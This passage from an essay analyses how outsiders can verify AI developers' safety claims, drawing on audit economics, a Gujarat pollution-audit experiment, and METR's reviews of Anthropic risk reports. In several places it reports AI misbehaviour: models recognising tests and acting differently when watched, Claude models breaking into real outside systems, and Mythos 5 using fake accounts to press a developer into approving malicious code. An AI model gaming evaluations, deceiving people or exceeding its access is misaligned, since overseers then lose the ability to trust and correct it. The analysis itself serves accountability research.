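Carroll and Egorov also prove that this method fails when the verdict depends on the weakest item. Suppose a developer says its model is completely safe in both areas. The regulator would always have to check cybersecurity to deter developers whose only weakness is there, and always have to check biology to deter those whose only weakness is there, which she can't do with one check. In general, one check can reveal everything if a strength in one area partly replaces a strength in another, but not if each makes the other more valuable. Catastrophic risk is closer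 to the second case, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe by being harmless in cybersecurity.

Carroll and Egorov's model has no fines, and fines make limited checking more useful. Suppose a dangerous model has a fault in one of ten areas, and an auditor always finds a fault in any area she checks. If she checks k areas at random, she finds the fault with probability q = k ÷ 10. With a gain of 10, a fine of 40 and an audit of every model, she has to expose at least 20% of false claims to deter them, so checking two areas is enough. With a fine of 1, she would have to check all ten. Two areas are enough only if the developer can't predict or influence which two she will choose.

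### Who should choose what to check

A speaker who can influence what the hearer checks will steer him towards the speaker's strengths. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a seller whose product has several features, each good or bad, and a buyer who can check only one. Suppose one of three features is good. A buyer who checks at random finds it a third of the time. If the seller recommends two features, including the good one, the chance rises to a half. If he recommends only the good one, the buyer always finds it and buys the product.

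The buyer knows that the seller recommends checking the best feature, but may still check it because a bad result would show that all the features are bad. Above a certain price, though, the buyer would do better to check a feature that the seller didn't recommend. A regulator who sets a high standard should likewise inspect something that the developer didn't recommend.

Burdea and colleagues tested whether this choice matters in practice. They recruited 192 students at the University of Nottingham to play 30 rounds of the card game. In half the sessions the speaker chose which card the hearer saw, and in the other half the hearer chose.

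| | Speaker chooses | Hearer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers who told the truth about a bad hand | 20% | 19% |
| Bad hands accepted, if one card was 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hands accepted, if neither card was 7 or more | 14% | 23% |
| Hearer's average score (1 for a correct decision) | 0.767 | 0.782 |

The difference in the hearers' scores was not statistically significant, so hearers lost little by letting the speaker choose. When speakers chose, they showed their higher card 96% of the time, and hearers could allow for that. When hearers chose, the extra freedom helped them little because they checked the card that the speaker said was higher only 65% of the time, although that was usually the better choice. In these sessions, a hearer would have scored 0.848 by always checking that card and accepting only when it was truthfully reported, it was 7 or more, and the claimed total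 was at least 11.

This is some evidence against the idea that an audit is worthless if the developer chooses what the auditor examines. But the hearers knew there were two cards, and the speaker had to show one of them in every round. One kind of bad hand, with one strong card and one weak card, also got through much more often when the speaker chose which card to show. A model with one excellent safeguard and one serious gap resembles such a hand.

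### When the developer can refuse

An *invited audit* is an outside inspection that the developer can refuse, limit in scope or keep from being published. It gives the developer one more fact to disclose or withhold, so it exposes bad news only if listeners assume that a refusal means bad news, as they do in unravelling.

Suppose audits are perfectly accurate and all 20 developers with dangerous models refuse them. Of the 80 with safe models, 24 also refuse, because an audit would delay the release or put trade secrets at risk. A model whose developer refuses then has a 55% chance of being safe. A regulator who needs 90% confidence blocks all 44 of these models, including the 24 safe ones. A customer who needs only 50% confidence would buy any of the 44, so the audits don't protect this customer from the dangerous models.

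In Townsend's contract, too, the informed party decides whether to ask for an audit. That works because both sides have agreed beforehand that the firm pays the full 40 if it doesn't ask for one. An invited audit could work just as well if a regulator or a group of large customers announced that they would treat every unaudited model as dangerous. Since the White House pledge is voluntary, hearers would have to impose any such consequence themselves.

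Even this would not be enough if the developer could hide unfavorable reports. Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of finding the fault in a dangerous model and never finds fault with a safe one. A clean report should then raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to 88.9%. But if the developer can secretly hire three independent auditors of this kind and publish only the best report, a dangerous model has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report. A reader who knew about this should raise her confidence only to 82.1%.

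Letting the developer control the scope can be worse still. If the developer knows which area is weak and leaves it out, the audit can't find the fault, so q falls to zero, and frequent audits and large fines have no effect. A reader of the clean report would have to notice what the auditor didn't examine, and the experiments on silence suggest that many readers would not.

### What an audit right has to contain

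An audit right removes the developer's veto over inspection, but that isn't enough if the developer still decides what the auditor sees or whether anyone hears the result. To deter false claims, the right has to cover five things:

- Access to the model, the test logs, the unsuccessful runs and the staff. An auditor who sees only the developer's summary can tell whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. If records expose half of all false claims and interviews expose half of the rest, q rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 40, the regulator can then audit 27% of claims instead of 40%.
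- Scope that the auditor decides. The developer can suggest where to look, and even influence the odds as in Carroll and Egorov's method, but it must not be able to exclude an area or learn in advance which ones the auditor will pick.
- Timing that lets the auditor act before the developer has profited from the claim. For a model that the company already uses internally, this means before that use begins, not just before the public release. Some visits should also come without warning, so that the developer can't prepare for them.
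- Publication of the auditor's conclusion, what she examined and which requests the developer turned down. Trade secrets and details that would help attackers can go to the regulator alone, but the developer shouldn't decide which details those are.
- Protection from retaliation, for both the auditor and the employees who talk to her. If employees stay silent because they fear dismissal, q falls back from 0.75 to 0.5. An auditor who depends on the developer for her next contract may hold back too.

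OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research meets part of the publication condition by making some refusals visible, which is useful even without a right to overrule them.

A right that the developer can't veto has its own drawbacks. Each outsider with access to a model's internal details could leak them. Employees who expect an auditor to read their messages may write less down, which would reduce q again. A developer may also cooperate more willingly with an auditor it has invited, and show her problems she wouldn't have known to look for. These are good reasons to limit how many people hold the right and what they can do with the information, but weaker reasons to give the developer a veto, because the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to use it.

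Audit rights can come from contracts as well as from laws. A hospital that buys an AI system could insist on all five conditions, and a large customer might get them. But it would have little reason to pay for checks on dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as the risk that the same model could help someone start a pandemic. The people at risk have no contract with the developer, so somebody else would have to hold the right on their behalf.

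## What makes an auditor believable

A regulator who sends an auditor to inspect a model still has to decide whether to believe the auditor, who is another informed speaker and may have her own bias. An auditor who wrongly passes a dangerous model may have found the fault and kept quiet, or she may have missed it. Better incentives can stop her from hiding a fault, but she needs better methods to detect one she would otherwise miss.

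### Why auditors go easy on the firms that pay them

Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency such as Moody's to rate how safe the bonds are. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that collects its fee only if the company agrees to publish the rating. No company pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns money only from good ones. If a bond defaults and investors learn that the agency had privately judged it risky, they ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates a bad rating when

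fee > P(default, given a bad test result) × value of its reputation.

Suppose half of all bonds are bad, a rating agency's tests are right 90% of the time, and bad bonds default 20% of the time. A bond that fails the tests then has an 18% chance of default. If the agency's reputation is worth 50, it expects to lose 9 by inflating that bond's rating, so it gains from doing so for any fee above 9. An AI auditor may run a much smaller risk. If her reputation is also worth 50 and there is only a 2% chance that anyone learns she passed a model she knew to be dangerous, she gains from passing it for any fee above 1.

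In this model, sophisticated investors see through inflated ratings, but trusting investors take them literally. Agencies inflate more in boom times, when there are more trusting investors and fewer defaults to expose them. They also inflate more for large or regular clients. A second agency can make matters worse, because the company being rated can collect two ratings and publish only the good one.

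Ratings can be too generous even if every rater is honest, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explain in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. The highest of several unbiased ratings is too high on average, like the best of several scores on Chatbot Arena. The more the raters disagree, the more it overstates. Suppose two auditors estimate a model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with independent, normally distributed errors. The higher estimate overstates safety by an average of 0.01 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and by 0.11 if the standard deviation is 0.2.

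Skreta and Veldkamp explain why shopping for ratings became a problem only when bonds became complicated. Agencies agreed about simple bonds, so companies gained little by hiding a rating. Rating complex mortgage securities took more judgement, so agencies disagreed more and companies gained more by hiding the worse ratings. AI safety assessments also depend heavily on judgement, so a developer that can choose which assessment to publish has much to gain.

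Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that payment by the issuer and shopping for ratings can each cause bias alone, so fixing only one is unlikely to be enough. Bolton and colleagues recommend making companies pay before they see the rating, and publishing every rating an agency produces. They add that somebody should then oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully.

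### When the developer can buy silence

A developer might also bribe an auditor who has found a problem. Kofman and Lawarree find in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) that punishing a firm's manager more harshly raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

In the earlier audit game, a developer gains 10 from a false claim and pays a fine of 40 if an auditor exposes it. Once the auditor has found the lie, the developer would pay up to 50 to keep her quiet. If the fine were 90, the developer would pay up to 100. The bribe could be the promise of another contract instead of cash.

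Suppose the regulator re-checks one audit in five, and a re-check always uncovers a hidden fault. The developer would now offer at most 40, because it would still lose 50 in a fifth of cases. An auditor who would lose more than 200 if caught would refuse that offer. With the fine at 90, that figure would have to be more than 400. A regulator who raises developers' fines may therefore have to raise auditors' penalties too.

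Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. The best contract may use external audits at random. Similarly, a developer's own safety team could test every model while outsiders repeat a random sample of its tests.

A regulator usually can't tell which auditors are corruptible. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that she must therefore reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including the honest ones, or accept weaker deterrence. In the audit game, honest auditors expose half of the false claims they audit, and the regulator has to audit 40% of claims to deter false ones. If a tenth of auditors would take a small bribe, she has to audit 44%. If half would, she has to audit 80%. Tolerating a few corruptible auditors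 may be cheaper than paying every auditor to refuse bribes.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas comes from a study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how factories were audited. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator a report.

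Some auditors were probably skipping measurements, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the usual one.

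| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the plant | a random draw |
| Who pays | the plant | a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks of the auditor's work | none announced | 20% of readings, by engineering colleges, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | none | in the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

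Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the usual system. The re-checks showed how inaccurate the auditors' reports were in each group.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
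| Airborne dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while 59% were above it in the re-checks. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the dust figures show that some auditors still skewed their results.

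Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

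The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences.

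Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, give some hints. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, relative to the trend and the comparison group. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the usual system after a re-check there, which suggests that the fear of re-checks mattered.

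The parts probably also depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately, and re-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded too.

### Financial audits after stricter rules

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect and fine the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that new rules also limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. But Congress rejected compulsory rotation of auditors, and companies still choose and pay them.

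Two decades later, inspectors from the new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, still found many poor audits. They reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, up from 40% in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in at least one area. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better. A gap in the evidence also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The figures don't show whether audits were worse before 2002, but they do show that supervision alone hasn't made careful work routine.

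Ratings also offer some evidence that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Who pays AI evaluators, and how small they are

METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident, is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It hasn't taken money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. This avoids the conflict of interest in the ratings model, where the client pays the fee.

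But developers give METR access to unreleased models and large amounts of free computing, both of which it needs. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Being able to withdraw access gives a developer some of the same influence that a client has over an auditor whose fee it pays.

Commercial evaluators can have more familiar conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this possible conflict. US rules on financial auditors address a similar risk, that an auditor will go easy on a client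 to protect other business with it.

METR has grown quickly. It received about $17 million from a philanthropic programme in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In the six months to August 2026, it raised around $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates* page. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in that much revenue in just over nine hours.

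METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. One of them spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system. Later, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Small teams can find important faults, but they can't examine everything a developer with thousands of employees does.

### The terms they work under

METR's most ambitious assessment so far shows how much a voluntary arrangement can achieve, and where it is weak. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

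Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also lists these limits:

- Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove private information about themselves, and METR told readers only if it judged the cuts highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR set a fairly high bar for challenging those cuts, partly to protect its working relationships.
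- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. A company's right to leave silently matters most for a reader, because the public report would look the same if another company had joined and then withdrawn over bad findings. As with a speaker who may have nothing to show, the reader can't tell whether silence hides bad news, and here the auditor is also bound to keep the secret.

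Evaluators also get little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra before its release but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

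Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. These rules protect developers but leave fewer colleagues who can check the researchers' work.

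Closer access can weaken independence in another way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish their findings. The company could remove secrets but not findings that were merely unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use than none. An auditor therefore needs to talk to employees without depending on their goodwill.

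Donations remove the fee, but developers still choose who assesses them and on what terms. To copy the Gujarat reform, governments could charge developers a levy, have an independent body assign evaluators at random, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder for AI because few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

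Re-checking would also be harder for AI models. A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, just as it can re-measure the dust in a chimney. But if the two teams disagree about whether the model's overall risk is "low", no instrument can show which of them is right.

### What a pass can prove

An honest auditor can still be wrong. Her *miss rate* is the share of dangerous models she passes, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe models she fails. Like a developer's own claim, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by a likelihood quotient, which here is (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ miss rate.

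The table assumes again that 80 of 100 models are safe.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a model is safe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 87.8% | 44% |
| 50% | 2% | 88.7% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 97.3% | 31% |
| 2% | 10% | 99.4% | 29% |

The value of a pass depends mostly on the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that the auditor passes. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% makes a fail much more convincing but hardly changes how convincing a pass is. If a regulator needs 99% confidence that a model that passes is safe, an auditor with a 10% false-alarm rate can miss at most 3.6% of dangerous models.

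Skill and honesty also limit each other's value. Suppose one auditor in ten passes every model, and the regulator can't tell which ones do. A pass from the auditor in the bottom row then gives the regulator only 96.9% confidence that the model is safe, instead of 99.4%. If the honest auditors missed half of all dangerous models, a pass would not be strong evidence, however honest or independent they were.

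### What evaluators say about their methods

Nobody knows how often evaluations miss catastrophic dangers, and evaluators acknowledge that their tests establish little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex.

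Models that can recognise a test cause a further problem. In Gujarat, plants knew in advance when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls for the day. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models also behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

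A second auditor may not solve this. If an auditor misses half of all dangerous models and raises no false alarms, a pass lifts the chance that a model is safe from 80% to 89%. A pass from a second such auditor lifts it to 94% if the two miss models for unrelated reasons, but adds nothing if both miss the same models because those models recognise tests. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

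Some results are still useful despite these weaknesses. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, also of Transluce, says it is hard to know whether evaluations are sufficient at any given time, but he counts them among the industry's best evidence about safety.

A regulator could measure part of the auditors' miss rate by having someone plant faults in test AI models and checking how many the auditors find. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An auditor with a miss rate above 3.6% would have less than a 5% chance of finding all of 81 independent planted faults. Passing this test would be good evidence of skill, but only at finding the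 kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

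## What outside checks of AI developers have found

Outside evaluators have compared several developers' safety claims with the evidence behind them. The most detailed comparisons concern Anthropic, which has let METR read internal versions of its risk reports. METR has accepted the company's main conclusions so far, but it has often found the evidence thin or the public wording less informative than the internal wording.

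### Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on the catastrophic risks from the models it had by 15 July. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report's argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

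Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

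How long someone can rely on a rating depends partly on the reason behind it. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, it is capable of causing one, and safeguards fail to stop it. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways to reach the same risk.

| Main reason the risk is low | Model is misaligned | Model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once models are certainly capable enough |
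|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training and safeguards | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Limited capabilities | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

Both rows justify the same rating today. If the next model is much more capable, the risk doubles in the first row and rises a hundredfold in the second. A hospital choosing a model to use this month may not care which row is right, but a regulator deciding whether to require better safeguards before the next release should care a great deal.

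Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did contain some unflattering facts, such as Anthropic's admission, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. But its readers couldn't tell how much worse the withheld examples would look.

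Anthropic told readers that it had redacted the report, so they could have assumed that the missing passages contained bad news, but a redaction may also hide a trade secret unrelated to risk. Anthropic may also have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what its monitoring missed could help someone evade it. Still, a reader of the public version would have been roughly right about the overall risk and too confident about the monitoring.

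METR's agreement should raise confidence in the "low" rating, but not by much. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that the risk is low. If a reviewer would agree with Anthropic 95% of the time when the risk is low and only 10% of the time when it is higher, the reviewer's agreement raises that confidence to 97%. But METR was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. If METR would agree 60% of the time when the risk is higher, its agreement should raise confidence only to 86%.

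Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could see what the company had removed from the public version, but not whether the internal report matched the company's logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

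### One confirmation and one poorly supported conclusion

An earlier check supported Anthropic's conclusion and its redactions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR read drafts with and without redactions, as well as other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from the two models in question, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was low, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Someone who had read only the public version could then be more confident in the conclusion and less worried that the missing passages would have changed it.

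The next check was less favorable to Anthropic. In February 2026, the company said there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The survey covered only 16 people. Even if they were a random sample and had all said that the model couldn't do such work, up to about 17% of the whole staff might have disagreed with them. METR (2026) also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's evaluators wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if they had seen only the report.

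METR agreed with Anthropic's February claim because of later evidence. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields. Anyone who believed Anthropic in February was therefore right, but the company hadn't supplied the evidence that METR relied on. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

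Outside evidence happened to support the rating for Opus 4.6, but this gives little reason to trust the developer's next claim, because a similar survey could produce the same reassuring result for a model that was capable of the work. METR also warned that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument had missed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

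In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

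The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but much less informative. As in the interval model, Anthropic revealed only a range, from 1 to 2, and its best estimate was at the very top. A reader who thought every figure in that range equally likely would have guessed 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A hearer should therefore have kept roughly the same view of the immediate danger but become more worried about how soon it might grow.

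METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

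The uncertainty around this figure is wide, as Brinsa reports:

- METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.
- METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic made a false statement. It also measures something slightly different, because it covers all causes of faster progress and runs to October. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

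Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has less reason to understate the speed-up in AI R&D, but it can still make mistakes.

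Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it to a second evaluator who is also bound to secrecy. Lilian Edwards, the law professor who worried about auditors' independence, told Krywko that decisions about redactions would be political and commercial, not technical.

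### Claims that changed because someone looked again

Preparing for an outside check can lead a developer to correct its own claim before the outsider has read anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

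Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up no further cases of similar or worse severity. The first count seems to have been an honest mistake, and it might have gone uncorrected for longer if nobody outside the company had been due to see the transcripts. The new count is more reliable because the search was much wider, but Anthropic still did the counting itself, with help from its own model.

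Anthropic made another correction in its August risk report, disclosing that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. This led it to worsen its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Admitting this went against the company's interest, which is some evidence of candour. But it also means that Anthropic's earlier assurances, which it presumably believed, had relied on a flawed safeguard.

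When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said misbehaviour was low in its automated tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave well in most automated tests and badly in a long hacking exercise. Someone who heard both should still have become more worried about what Mythos 5 would do with a difficult goal and internet access. Anthropic and the institute each found that it was the most aggressive model they had tested.

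They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, in which case the better behaviour should carry over to ordinary use. The other is that the newer models recognise when someone is testing them, in which case it may not. We would expect good test results under either explanation, so more results of the same kind won't settle the question. The institute and Anthropic would need a test that the models can't recognise, or a way to tell when the models have recognised one.

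### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined what happens after outsiders report a problem. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), they collected evaluations of advanced AI models published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations.

| What they counted | Number |
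|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that they could trace to a particular model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on empirical evidence and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes it harder for companies to dismiss the adverse findings as trivial. The other 909 findings weren't necessarily reassuring, since a finding could also be excluded for not concerning an identifiable model or developer.

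To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. A company would therefore count as not having responded if it quietly fixed a fault, or if it announced a better safeguard without mentioning the evaluators who had shown the need for it.

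Only 25 of the 179 significant findings had a qualifying response, but the other 86% can include problems that companies fixed. If companies document and attribute half of their fixes, they fixed about 50 of the problems, or 28%. If they do so for only one fix in five, they fixed about 125, or 70%. Nobody knows the true proportion. A company may keep quiet about a fix because it doesn't want to advertise a fault or expose itself to lawsuits, and it may have fixed the problem before the evaluators published.

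Even a documented response doesn't prove that a fix works. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found flaws in the system and have not verified OpenAI's claim that it fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

The study measured companies' responses, not the accuracy of their earlier claims, so it doesn't show how often developers' safety claims are false. Even if a developer truthfully says that outsiders test its models, a hearer can't conclude that it deals with the problems they find. For most of the serious problems in the sample, the public record doesn't show whether the developer dealt with them.

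Governments made little visible use of the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### The claims that nobody could check

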